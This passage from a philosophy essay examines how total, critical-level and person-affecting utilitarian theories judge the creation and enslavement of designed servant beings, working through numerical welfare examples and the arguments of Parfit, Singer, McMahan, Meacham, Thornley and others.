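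The example also shows why slavery can be wasteful. Suppose welfare could be transferred like money. The free being could then transfer 40 to existing people, which would leave them with a gain of 30, as under Hold, and leave the being with 30 instead of 20. Everyone would do at least as well as under slavery. But makers who can choose which creature to design have no reason to stop at 40. They could design one that would accept a debt of 69 and still barely want to exist. Hanson's first condition offers little protection, since the makers choose what the creature wants.

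### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view also concerns creatures that are just barely glad to exist. In Parfit's original version of the repugnant conclusion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, any population of at least ten billion people who live very well is worse than some much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. This follows from the formula, because a large enough N makes up for any Q above zero. The same reasoning applies to small numbers of slaves. Creating sixty-one slaves, each with a welfare of 1 and of no use to anybody, gives a total of 61, which is more than the 60 from creating one free being.

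Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. *Population Ethics* sets out Parfit's "mere addition paradox", which starts from a population whose members all live very well. Adding a second group with somewhat worse lives does not seem to make things worse, provided those lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything. It then seems to be an improvement if everyone comes to live equally well, at a level slightly above the average of the two groups. The result is a larger population whose members live less well than the original members did, and repeating the two steps often enough leads to lives barely worth living.

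The worked example has much the same structure. Going from None to Hold adds a being whose life is worth living, and existing people gain as well. Going from Hold to Free increases total welfare and ends the being's servitude. Anyone who thinks both steps are improvements has to accept that Free is better than None, even though existing people are 10 worse off in Free than in None. A critic of servitude will want to reject the first step, but must then say that adding a life worth living can make things worse even when everyone else gains from it.

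Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that opposition to it rests on a bare appeal to intuition, and that several things may distort that intuition. *Population Ethics* lists some of them: people cannot picture very large numbers, they forget that a life barely worth living is good for the person who lives it, and they imagine themselves as members of one of the populations. The point about large numbers does not explain away the intuition about Kavka's couple, who create one slave. The point about lives barely worth living is more relevant, because anyone who hears the word "slave" is likely to think of a life that is not worth living.

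Someone can accept that a vast, barely happy population would be better than a small, flourishing one without being committed to creating it, as the title of the blog post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* suggests. With a fixed budget, lives at a welfare level of 1 give a larger total than lives at a level of 90 only if each costs less than a ninetieth as much. If keeping a mind running is a large part of its cost, it will usually be better to create fewer minds and treat them well. This is a reason to expect total utilitarians to avoid mass servitude in practice, but like the objection from opportunity cost, it depends on how much the different lives cost.

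### Replacing one servant with another

Total utilitarians also have to say what may be done to a servant when a better model becomes available. This debate began with farm animals. In 1896, the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. Its premise is that killing an animal does no harm overall if another animal with an equally pleasant life takes its place. The same argument could be made about servants, who would not exist without the demand for them.

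Singer argues that anyone who uses this argument to defend eating meat must also accept an unpleasant practice involving humans. In his example, parents could have a clone of their child made as a source of organs. Scientists would alter the clone so that its mind never developed beyond an infant's, carers would keep it happy, and surgeons would eventually kill it painlessly. The money from its organs would pay for more clones. A follower of Stephen could point out that the clone has the strongest interest in the demand for organs, since it would not exist without that demand.

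On the total view, a being matters only as a place where welfare occurs. Singer compares it to a receptacle that we may break if we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. Suppose a servant's remaining life would contain 30 units of welfare, and a newer model running on the same hardware would have 40 and be just as useful. If nobody else is affected, the owner must delete the old servant to make room for the new one. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to frequent replacements of this kind. Most people would think an owner who did this had committed murder.

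Singer wanted to show that persons, who can see themselves as existing over time, are not replaceable. He was then a preference utilitarian, who measured outcomes mainly by how far they satisfied preferences. Killing a person frustrates their desire to go on living. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh that desire, so can the satisfied preferences of a newly created person.

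Singer answered with what he called the debit view, on which creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. People do not make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. This answer would also weaken the case for willing servants. If makers give a being a longing to do laundry and then give it laundry, they have only met a need they created. Not counting any pleasure the servant takes in the work, its 60 would fall to zero, leaving only the 30 that existing people gain.

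McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. Everyone begins life without desires. If satisfying a desire only cancelled a debit, satisfied desires could never make a life good, and any unsatisfied desire would make it bad. McMahan thinks the debit view fits desires that matter only if the person is going to stay alive, such as most people's desire for water, but not desires that give people a reason to stay alive, such as a wish to finish a book or bring up a child. A defender of willing servants can say that the servant's love of its work is a desire of this second kind.

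To avoid the conclusion that nobody should have children, Singer counted pleasure and other goods as well as preferences. McMahan replies that this leads to a dilemma. If those goods can outweigh the frustrated desires in a new life, enough new lives can also outweigh one person's desire to go on living, and persons are replaceable. If they can never outweigh frustrated desires, it is wrong to have children. McMahan concludes that the impersonal form of the theory makes persons replaceable, whether it measures pleasure or satisfied desires. An impersonal theory allows a gain in one life to make up for a loss in another, even if the life with the gain would not otherwise exist.

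McMahan also criticises Singer's use of the non-identity problem. Parfit thought that a woman who could avoid having a child with a disability by waiting a few months had as much reason to wait as a pregnant woman had to take a pill that would cure her child. But in both cases, the same number of people will live whatever the woman decides. McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Each adds sixty years of life, yet it is hard to believe that the reasons are equally strong. So Parfit's judgement supports making the independent being instead of the servant when the makers will create exactly one of them, but it does not show that they must create the servant if the alternative is to create no one.

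McMahan thinks that people have some reason to create a good life and a much stronger reason to protect the interests of someone who exists, but he accepts that enough new lives would outweigh one existing person's interest. This is among his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism. He thinks the best protection for persons is a constraint against harming and killing them, which extreme circumstances could override. Total utilitarianism treats enslaving the same way as killing, since only 41 points of benefit to others would justify holding the unwilling being.

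### Giving new lives less weight

Some consequentialists agree with McMahan that reasons to create people are weaker than reasons to help them, but do not accept constraints. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) rejects the common view that people have strong reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Chappell distinguishes reasons directed at a particular person from undirected reasons to make the world better. Saving a child's life is good for that child and also makes the world better, so we have both kinds of reason to do it. Creating a happy child makes the world better too, but a couple who remain childless let nobody down and wrong no one, so they have a reason to create the child, but a weaker one.

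This explains why failing to create a servant is less serious than failing to help someone. Whether it helps with servitude is another matter. Suppose that the welfare of a being whose existence depends on the choice counts for a fraction *w* of the welfare of existing people. In the unwilling case, the totals are:

- Hold: 30 + 20*w*
- Free: −10 + 70*w*

If *w* is one half, Hold comes to 30 + 10 = 40 and Free to −10 + 35 = 25. Creating a slave is still better than creating nobody, because existing people profit from it, and it is now also better than creating a free being. Free is better than Hold only if *w* is greater than 0.8.

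A defender can answer that the discount should apply only to the comparison between existing and not existing. Since the same being would exist under Hold and under Free, the difference of 50 between its two possible lives should count in full. Free then beats Hold by 10, as before, and also beats None. But this answer does not work when the makers are choosing between the willing servant and the independent being, because those are different individuals. At half weight, the servant's total is 30 + 30 = 60 and the independent being's is −10 + 55 = 45. On the full total view, the independent being had the higher total, which counted against making the servant. The discount removes that objection.

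### Permitting without requiring

Another reply is that people do not always have to do what is best. On a satisficing version of consequentialism, an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. If an outcome with a total of 0 is good enough, the makers may create nobody, so they have no duty to create a slave.

Unfortunately, so does the duty to free it. Most people would want a theory to permit None and Free and to forbid Hold. In the unwilling case, these have totals of 0, 60 and 50 respectively, so any minimum standard that permits None also permits Hold. A scalar version, which ranks acts as better or worse without calling any of them wrong, has a similar difficulty, since it still ranks creating a slave above creating no one. To get the intuitive result, a theory has to rank the outcomes in a different order.

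### A higher threshold for new lives

Critical-level utilitarianism, discussed in Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (2008), does change the order. On this theory, a new life adds value only if its welfare is above some critical level. A life below that level makes the outcome worse, even if it is worth living. *Population Ethics* gives the formula N × (Q − α), where α is the critical level. The total view is the special case in which α is 0.

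Suppose the critical level is 55. Existing people are there under every option, so we subtract this level only from the new being's welfare. In the unwilling case, Hold comes to 20 − 55 + 30 = −5, and Free comes to 70 − 55 − 10 = 5. None stays at 0, so Free is best and Hold is worst, which is the order most people would want. Any level between 50 and 60 gives the same order.

But the result reverses if existing people gain 36 from the slave's labour instead of 30, because Hold then has a value of 1 and is again better than creating no one. The critical level also doesn't affect the choice between Hold and Free, because it lowers the value of both by the same amount. If the being's labour is worth more than 40, Hold is still better than Free, however high the level is.

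A positive critical level also leads to the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to create a person whose life is not worth living than to create people whose lives are. At a level of 55, two slaves who each have a welfare of 20 and benefit nobody make the outcome worse by 70, while one person with a welfare of −10 makes it worse by only 65. Some philosophers avoid this by replacing the level with a range, so that adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If the range runs from 0 to 55, Hold and None in the unwilling case cannot be ranked against each other. On this theory, the makers have no duty to create a slave, but also no reason not to.

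A critical level of 55 doesn't rule out creating the willing servant, since creating and holding it still has a value of 60 − 55 + 30 = 35. Creating it would be worse than creating no one only if the critical level were above 90. It would then also be wrong to create the free being with a welfare of 70, unless its existence benefited other people by more than 20.

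## What person-affecting utilitarianism implies

On the total view, a new being's own welfare counts in favour of creating it, even if it will be a slave. Person-affecting utilitarians leave that welfare out. Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) argues that utilitarians have moral reason to do something only if it changes how happy somebody is. Narveson imagined a king who promises the people of Fervia that their general happiness will rise, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be happier. Narveson thought the same was true of a couple who expect to have a happy child. Nobody already alive becomes happier, and the child does not become happier than it was before, because it did not exist. Apart from its effects on other people, he concluded, having the child is "purely a matter of taste".

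Creating a slave affects other people, since they want its labour. On his last page, Narveson reported the objection that his view gives people a right to "increase slave populations in order to benefit the rest". He wrote that he believed this was false but had no space to discuss it.

Narveson's article contains two ideas that lead to different replies. One is that the moral reasons for having a child come from its effects on other people. The other is that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible. Narveson noticed that a couple would breach such a duty by having a child they knew would be less happy than it could have been. He doubted that utilitarians have this duty, but later philosophers built a theory on a similar idea.

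### People who will exist anyway

The narrow view develops the first idea by counting only the welfare of those who exist whichever option the makers choose. In the unwilling case, the new being does not exist under None, so its welfare does not count. The effects on existing people are 0 for None, +30 for Hold and −10 for Free. On this view, the makers should therefore create the being and hold it. This is harsher than the total view, on which Free was slightly better than Hold. Freedom would be worth 50 to the being, but this does not count on the narrow view because the makers could also create nobody.

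The verdict changes once the being exists. Its prospects and the value of its labour are the same as they were the day before, but its makers can no longer choose not to create it, so its welfare now counts in full. Freeing it would raise its welfare by 50 and lower other people's by 40, so the makers must free it.

If the makers foresee this change, what they should do depends on how they expect to behave. If they expect to do their duty, creating the being will lead to Free and leave them 10 worse off, so they should create nobody. That conclusion is welcome, although the reason for it is the makers' loss from releasing the being. If they expect to ignore their duty, creating the being will lead to Hold and a gain of 30, so the narrow view favours creating it. It even favours giving up the power to release the being, for instance by selling it in advance to someone who will never release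 it. Kavka's couple did much the same when they signed a contract they could not break. A theory is seriously flawed if it lets makers justify creating a slave by being unscrupulous or by making themselves unable to release it.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a policy called resolute choice, in which people adopt a permissible long-term plan at the start and then stick to it. This would remove the reversal but give the wrong result. On the narrow view, the best plan at the start is to create a slave and keep it, so makers who followed this policy would keep the slave even though its freedom now mattered more than their gains.

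A principle discussed by Chappell, who does not accept the narrow view, works better. Chappell suggests that people might have to avoid acts they can predict they will have reason to regret. In one example, somebody can create no one, create Ann with a welfare of 1 and Ben with 9, or create Ann alone with 10. If they create both, then once Ann exists they have reason to regret not creating her alone. Similarly, makers who choose Hold will have reason to regret not choosing Free. Neither None nor Free leads to such regret, and the narrow view recommends None of the two. The principle applies even to makers who leave themselves no later choice, because they could have chosen Free at the start. But if the being's labour is worth more than 40, holding it remains the best option after it exists, so the makers have no reason to regret choosing Hold.

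### How far each person falls short

The second idea leads to what Meacham calls the harm-minimising view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. He presents it as roughly a quantitative version of a view that Melinda Roberts published in 1998. A person's shortfall in an outcome is the gap between their welfare in that outcome and the highest welfare they have in any outcome the agent could bring about, treating non-existence as 0. The harm in an outcome is the sum of the shortfalls of everyone who exists in it. On this view, the right option is the one with the least harm.

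| Case | Option | New being's shortfall | Existing people's shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | None | – | 30 | 30 |
| Unwilling | Hold | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Unwilling | Free | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Willing | None | – | 30 | 30 |
| Willing | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Willing | Free | 40 | 40 | 80 |

In the unwilling case, the makers should create nobody. Unlike the narrow view, this view counts the being's loss of freedom against Hold even before the being exists. If the makers choose None, no being exists to fall short of anything.

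The result depends on Free being possible. Meacham gives a simpler case in which an agent can create no one or create someone with a welfare of 5. Both are permissible. But if the agent could also give the same person a welfare of 10, creating them with 5 becomes wrong. This violates a familiar principle of rational choice, that adding a third option should not change how the other two compare. Meacham argues that any theory that keeps the intuitive judgements in Parfit's mere addition paradox must violate this principle. The principle is also easy to give up for slavery, because whether someone could have freed a slave seems highly relevant to whether they wronged the slave.

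The same feature works against a slave who could never have been free. If the makers' only options are None and Hold, the slave's highest possible welfare is 20. It has no shortfall under Hold, while existing people are 30 short under None, so the makers must create and hold it. If the child of Kavka's couple could not have existed without the contract, the couple are in the same position and would do wrong by refusing the money. Roberts can resist this conclusion because she thinks the couple could have conceived the same child and kept it free. Makers who merely refuse to pay for Free still have it as an option. But the bank they ask for a loan can choose only between None and Hold, so on this view it must lend them the money.

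Even where Free is possible, enough profit can justify Hold. The slave's shortfall is always 50, while the shortfall under None is whatever existing people would have gained from the slave's labour. If that gain exceeds 50, the makers must create the slave. On this view, existing people lose the profits of slavery by going without a slave, though few would think they had any claim to those profits. The view also forbids Free, because Free leaves existing people 10 worse off than None. Someone who condemns slavery has no reason to condemn makers who willingly accept that loss to give a free being a life worth 70.

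These disagreements disappear once the being exists. The same people are then in every option, so each person's highest possible welfare is fixed, and the option with the smallest total shortfall also has the greatest total welfare. Total utilitarians and both kinds of person-affecting utilitarian agree that the makers must free the unwilling being, but that they would have to keep it enslaved if its labour were worth more than 40.

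Person-affecting and impersonal utilitarians may still disagree about the reason to free a slave. Bader objects in *Person-affecting utilitarianism* that impersonal utilitarians want people to be happy because this makes the world better, not for those people's own sake. For a person-affecting utilitarian, the reason to free the slave is that freedom is better for the slave. This seems a more fitting reason, but it is no stronger than the impersonal one when others have more to gain from the slavery.

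### Why both views accept the willing servant

In the willing case, the narrow view again gives +30 for Hold before creation. It still favours Hold once the servant exists, because holding the servant is then better for it by 40 and for existing people by 40. On the harm-minimising view, Hold involves no shortfall for anybody. On both views, as on the total view, the makers must therefore create the servant and hold it.

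Person-affecting utilitarians reach this conclusion because existing people gain 30. They do not count the servant's happiness as a reason to create it. If creating the servant neither benefited nor burdened existing people, the makers could either create it or not. The servant's happiness matters only because it removes the objection to Hold.

Makers can also remove that objection by designing a being that could not enjoy freedom, which is more disturbing than making service more enjoyable. The harm-minimising view counts against Hold only the gap between the being's life in service and the best life it could have had, and either design closes that gap. Suppose the makers design a being whose welfare would be 20 whether they held it or freed it. It would live no better than the unwilling slave, but it would have no shortfall under Hold, so the view would require the makers to create and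 hold it. Critics who appeal to autonomy and self-respect object to this kind of design, but the view gives their objection no weight because it measures a being's losses against what its makers have made it able to enjoy.

### Miserable lives and happy lives

The slave's life in the worked example is worth living. If it were not, most people would see the slave's misery as a reason not to create the slave, but they do not think a child's future happiness is itself a moral reason to have the child. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry.

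The narrow view violates the first half. If the slave's welfare under Hold were −20, or even −1,000, the narrow view would still exclude it before creation and give Hold +30. Narveson himself thought there was a duty not to have miserable children. He compared duties to general statements such as "if anyone is suffering, relieve them". Nobody has to create a person to comply with such a duty, since it cannot be broken where there is nobody to suffer. But a couple break it if they have a child who they know will be miserable and whose misery they cannot relieve.

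Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, develops this into a general account. He argues that the asymmetry seems puzzling only because philosophers treat well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. In his view, our reasons to give people well-being depend on those people existing. Similarly, anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to have more of them to keep. If Frick is right, makers cannot defend themselves by saying they did the slave a favour when they gave it a life worth living. They had no reason to create that life for its own sake, and once the slave exists they have a strong reason to treat it well.

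Chappell thinks the asymmetry confuses whether people have a duty to have children with whether a new happy life is good. People have no such duty, but a new happy life can still be good, just as helping the poor can be good even though there are limits on how much people must give. A duty to have children would be too demanding, since pregnancy alone is arguably a greater burden than giving up a kidney. To separate the two questions, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. Eating the apple seems wrong. Because this case involves no pregnancy or child-rearing, Chappell concludes that the prospect of happy lives gives people a moral reason.

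The example is persuasive, and it is closer to making artificial servants than to having children, since makers might create a being with little effort. But the example helps the critic of slavery less than Frick's view does. If the happiness of future beings counts in favour of creating them, then the willing servant's welfare of 60 counts, and even the unwilling slave's 20 counts for something. Chappell still accepts a weaker asymmetry, on which there is more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones.

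Neither version bans creating miserable slaves. The asymmetry gives a reason against creating them, but profit can outweigh it. Suppose again that the slave's welfare under Hold is −20. If Free is possible, the harm-minimising view gives Hold a shortfall of 90 and easily rules it out. If Free is impossible, the best outcome for the slave is never to exist, which counts as 0, so the slave's shortfall under Hold is only 20. Existing people are still 30 short under None, so the view requires the makers to create the miserable slave. The total view requires this too, since 30 − 20 is more than 0. Counting misery double would raise the slave's shortfall to 40 and reverse the verdict, but it would reverse again if existing people gained more than 40.

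### Creating a servant or someone freer

When the makers could create only one being, the total view favoured the independent one (110, with a loss of 10 for existing people) over the willing servant (60, with a gain of 30 for existing people). On the harm-minimising view, if the two beings are different individuals, the makers should create the servant, because neither being could have been better off and existing people gain from the servant.

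Meacham proposes to avoid this by pairing up, for moral purposes, as many people as possible across the outcomes, even if they are not strictly the same individuals. This lets him say that Parfit's fourteen-year-old should wait, because "her child" would then be better off. If we pair the servant with the independent being, the servant falls 50 short. The total shortfalls are then 30 for creating nobody, 50 for creating the servant and 40 for creating the independent being, as in the unwilling case. The makers should therefore create nobody or, if they must create one of the two, the independent being.

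This makes the theory less clearly person-affecting, as Meacham half acknowledges when he allows that some may call it only "person-affecting-ish". The servant could never have had the other being's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general doubt about whether such proposals still explain the wrong by what is bad for the person concerned. The theory's objection, like the total view's appeal to opportunity cost, is also not to servitude as such.

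Thornley argues that every person-affecting view goes wrong in choices of this kind. The argument begins with a choice between creating Amy, with a welfare of 1, and creating Bobby, with 100. Thornley calls views that permit creating Amy narrow, and these include the harm-minimising view without Meacham's pairing. Wide views, such as Meacham's full theory, require creating Bobby. The argument applies to servitude if Amy is a barely contented servant, Bobby is a flourishing free being, and neither affects anyone else.

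Against views that permit creating Amy, Thornley adds a third option, which is to create both with a welfare of 10. There are three possible responses:

- If creating Amy alone is still permissible, the makers may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too.
- If creating both is permissible, they may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to add a servant with a mediocre life.
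- If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy.

The narrow view of the worked example permits all three options, because whether Amy or Bobby exists depends on what the makers do, so it has both of the first two faults. The harm-minimising view without the pairing gives the third response. Amy falls 9 short if the makers create her alone, Bobby falls 90 short if they create both, and nobody falls short if they create Bobby alone. Thornley compares this response to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

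This looks less absurd in the case of slavery. The harm-minimising view follows the same pattern there, since it allows Hold when Free is impossible and forbids it when Free is possible, even though Free is itself wrong on that view. But being able to free a slave can surely make it indefensible to plan on keeping one, even if the makers ought not to have spent the money on creating a free being. Thornley's best reply is that the complaint backfires, because the makers avoid shortchanging Amy by never creating her, which is no better for her. The same is true of the slave, so the harm-minimising view gives an odd explanation of why creating it is wrong, even if the verdict is right.

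Wide views face a problem when the makers decide in stages. Suppose a firm decides this year whether to create Amy and next year whether to create Bobby. Person-affecting views treat each decision, taken alone, as optional. But if the firm creates Amy and later declines to create Bobby, the outcome is the same as if it had chosen Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid. If this sequence is permissible, the firm can avoid the prohibition by splitting one decision into two. If it is not, a firm that created Amy decades ago must now create Bobby, although this does nothing for Amy.

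A wide view could condemn the firm only if it planned from the start to create Amy and not Bobby. Thornley doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, though anyone who accepts Kavka's rule against creating people merely as a means already thinks they do. It is harder for this reply to explain for whose sake the firm must create Bobby. It cannot be for Amy's sake, since her life is already settled. If it is for Bobby's, the firm would have the same reason to create him even if it had never created Amy. Thornley concludes that people must create good lives when all else is equal. That duty would count against creating servants in place of beings with better lives, but it would also require makers to create a contented servant when the alternative is to create no one.

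### The versions nearest to a prohibition

The harm-minimising view forbids creating the unwilling slave in the worked example, but it also forbids too much else. Meacham considers a choice between creating no one, creating two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and creating the same two with 6 and 9. In either outcome where they exist, one of them would have been 1 better off in the other, so the view requires creating no one. Thornley points out that anyone expecting twins is in roughly this position, since they could always give either twin a little more attention at the other's expense. Few people would conclude that it is wrong to have twins.

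*Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell 2026) examines attempts to repair the theory. The most useful one here is Joe Horton's, which permits an option if nobody could reasonably object to it. As Campbell restates it, a person who has not consented to an option can reasonably object to it if some alternative is better for that person, gives more total welfare to the people who exist under the original option, produces more total welfare overall, and is not itself open to reasonable objection.

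In the unwilling case, this theory gives the verdicts that most people want. The being can object to Hold, because Free is better for it and raises the total from 50 to 60. Existing people would prefer Hold to None, but they cannot object to None on that ground, because Hold is itself open to objection. They would also prefer None or Hold to Free, but they cannot object to Free, because both alternatives give them and the being less in total. So the makers may create a free being or nobody, but they may not create a slave.

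Horton's theory also has faults. Campbell describes a choice between creating Ella alone with a welfare of −9, creating Ella and Fred with 1 each, and creating Ella with −10 and Fred with 1,000. Horton's theory permits the first option, which creates only a miserable life when two good ones were possible. Campbell also proves that every theory of this family has at least one serious defect: it permits this kind of sadism, permits unlimited harm, sometimes makes every option wrong, or implies that people should avoid creating good lives merely because those lives could have been better, a worse form of the problem with twins.

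Bader's approach suggests another way to reach the same verdicts in the unwilling case. He doubts that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and concludes that the least objectionable form of utilitarianism compares only outcomes with the same number of people. Hold and Free are then comparable, and Free is better by 10, but neither is comparable with None. If the makers may choose any option that is not worse than another, they may choose None or Free but not Hold. Where Free is impossible, they may create the slave but do not have to, which is an improvement on Horton's theory. But the approach also provides no objection to creating a miserable slave who could never be free, because that outcome is not comparable with creating no one.

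Horton's theory is therefore the closest of these to a deontological prohibition, because it rules out Hold, permits Free, and can count a slave's misery against creating it. But unless the people who would benefit agree to go without, it still requires the makers to create and hold the willing servant, or an unwilling slave who could never be free but whose life is worth living. It also rules out Hold only when Free has the greater total, so the slave can no longer reasonably object to being held once its labour is worth more than 40 to others.

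## Building the wrong of enslavement into the value of outcomes

Most of the utilitarian theories discussed so far permit slavery because a large enough gain in other people's welfare can outweigh it. But consequentialism alone does not specify what makes an outcome good. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, imagines a consequentialist who is told that his theory ignores someone's rights and offers to build them into his account of the good. A consequentialist could do the same with slavery, either by revising his account of what makes a life go well or by counting enslavement as bad in itself.

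### Theories of welfare

The worked example gives the willing servant a welfare of 60, which assumes that a life of service goes well for a servant who welcomes it. Whether it does depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually take welfare to be pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or having things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

If welfare is pleasure, a servant that enjoys its work lacks nothing that matters to its welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, combining this theory with utilitarianism notoriously implies that we ought to lobotomise people if they would then enjoy simple bodily pleasures without intellectual discontent, and total pleasure would be greater. Designing a contented servant produces much the same result without surgery.

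Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures is meant to avoid such implications, because he held that no quantity of lower pleasure could equal enough higher pleasure. This rules out the lobotomy and favours creating one philosopher over any number of launderers. But it can also favour slavery. If slaves do the housework while their owners read and think, the owners gain higher pleasures, and enough of these would outweigh any loss of bodily comfort to the slaves. The slaves' lost chances to read and think would count against slavery, but a designed launderer might have no taste for either.

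If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, it depends on how well what someone gets matches what they want. Danaher's account for the IEET traces Petersen's argument to this idea, since a servant that wants to do laundry can be as satisfied as anyone else. The standard difficulty is adaptive desires, which people have adjusted to bad circumstances. A woman born into slavery may stop wanting freedom because she has no hope of it. If only satisfied desires matter, her owner has made her life better by destroying her hope of freedom.

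One remedy is to count only the desires an enslaved person would have if she knew the alternatives and were under no pressure. She would presumably want to be free. But a willing servant, as Bales defines it, has no desires contrary to its service. If its makers controlled its desires thoroughly enough, it would still have none even if it knew the alternatives and were under no pressure, so the remedy would fail.

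Another remedy is to ignore any desire that somebody implanted for their own benefit. The servant's 60 could then fall to 0, as on Singer's debit view, but total utilitarianism would still require the makers to create it because existing people gain 30. This remedy also implies that the makers would not harm the servant by taking its work away, which is hard to believe because the servant longs for that work.

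An objective list does better, because it can include freedom and friendship. Suppose freedom adds 75 to the willing servant's welfare, whether or not it wants to be free. Its welfare under Free is then 95, and the totals are 90 for Hold and 85 for Free. Free would be the best option only if freedom added more than 80, which is more than everything the servant gets from the work it loves. Even then, Hold would be better than None, because a life can lack important goods and still be worth living.

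The list makes a bigger difference to the harm-minimising view, which makers could otherwise satisfy by designing a being unable to enjoy freedom. If freedom is good for the servant even though it can't enjoy it, the servant falls 35 short under Hold. The total shortfalls are then 30 for None, 35 for Hold and 40 for Free, so on this view the makers should create nobody.

However, the makers can give the servant freedom by letting it leave. If it stays by choice, it has both its freedom and its work, and a list of goods that includes freedom now favours creating it. A critic could add other goods to the list that the servant would lack even if it were free to leave, such as friendship between equals, a variety of pursuits, or autonomy in Bales's sense. Lacking these would make its life poorer than a human's, but only something positively bad could make it worse than no life.

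### Creating beings with humane values

Another proposal values what kind of creature exists as well as how well it lives. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to the worry that utilitarians would replace humanity with creatures that are easier to please. It proposes that a population with less welfare can be better than one with more if its members have "humane values", meaning the complex mixture of things that humans care about. Simple creatures' welfare would still matter once they existed, and having to divert resources to them is a reason not to create them.

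This counts against a servant that wants only to do laundry. But the author allows people to create simple creatures if the benefits to those with humane values outweigh the cost of looking after the creatures. The post gives companion animals as an example, and in the comments the author extends the exception to creatures that provide "companionship or service". That exception could cover the laundry servant, although its makers would have to give it a good life.

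The proposal is even less help with the unwilling slave, who may have all the ordinary human values, including a love of freedom. It would count in favour of creating this slave over the willing servant. If someone designs a servant with wide interests and then refuses to let it leave, the proposal counts against this only insofar as it reduces the servant's welfare.

Its comparisons can also conflict. The author would rather create humans with a total welfare of 50 than happy animals with a total of 100, and thinks it might be acceptable to create those happy animals along with suffering ones whose total is −75. But replacing the happy animals with the preferred humans would bring the overall total to −25, which the author thinks would be bad. To resolve this, the author proposes that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with a positive total. One reader replied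 that happy animals in a remote part of the universe could then determine whether it was right to create humans here, although the two groups would never affect each other.

### A penalty for each enslavement

A more direct approach is to subtract an amount *v* from the value of an outcome for each enslavement in it. This is consistent with consequentialism because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to be everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. G. E. Moore argued that pleasure is not the only good, and that some things are good without being good for anyone. Slavery might similarly be bad in itself, beyond its effects on the slave's welfare.

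In the unwilling case, the value of Hold becomes 50 − *v*, so Hold is worse than None if *v* is greater than 50. In the willing case, it becomes 90 − *v*, so Hold is worse than None only if *v* is greater than 90. Unlike a critical level, which lowers the value of Hold and Free equally, the penalty lowers only Hold, so it also gives the makers more reason to free a being that already exists. If *v* is 100, they may keep the unwilling being only if its labour is worth more than 140 to others, compared with 40 without the penalty.

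A large enough benefit to others still makes slavery the best option. With *v* at 100, creating and enslaving the unwilling being is better than creating no one if others gain more than 80, and better than freeing it if they gain more than 140. For any finite *v*, enough people gaining one point each would justify the slavery.

One could instead subtract *v* from the slave's own welfare, so that the objection to slavery is that it harms the slave. But the total for Hold is the slave's welfare plus what others gain, so if others gain 30, the total can be negative only if the slave's welfare is below −30. Whenever others profit, then, a penalty large enough to rule out creating the slave implies that the slave's life is not worth living. Applied to history, this would mean that millions of people would have been better off if they had never been born, and that a doctor who saved a slave's life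 usually harmed him. Many enslaved people plainly valued their lives, and most of us would trust them about that.

If the penalty *v* is not part of anyone's welfare, the slave's life can be good for the slave even though its enslavement makes the world worse. But the penalty also applies when enslaved parents have a child. If the child's welfare is 20 and *v* is 100, the birth makes the outcome worse by 80, leaving aside the effects on others. This conflicts with Kazez's condition that a principle should not condemn American slaves for having children.

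It is also unclear how the penalty should depend on time. If it builds up evenly over the slave's life, ending that life early avoids part of it. If the unwilling slave died painlessly halfway through, the slave would lose 10 and other people would lose 15, but 50 of the penalty would be avoided. If nobody could free the slave, the theory would favour killing it. If the penalty is instead the same however long the slavery lasts, releasing the slave after the first day avoids none of it, so the theory again permits the makers to keep the slave for a benefit to others of little more than 40.

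### A penalty that outweighs everything else

A consequentialist can count slavery as so bad that no amount of welfare outweighs it, so that profits cannot justify it. Brown quotes James Dreier's suggestion that an absolute ban on breaking promises can become a "lexically prior negative weight". Applied to slavery, this means that the outcome with fewer enslavements is always better, and welfare matters only when the numbers are equal. Hold is then worse than both None and Free, however many people would gain from it and however contented the servant is.

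But the same ranking would require us to let a city drown to prevent one more enslavement. It would even rank humanity's painless extinction above its survival, since people will very probably enslave somebody again.

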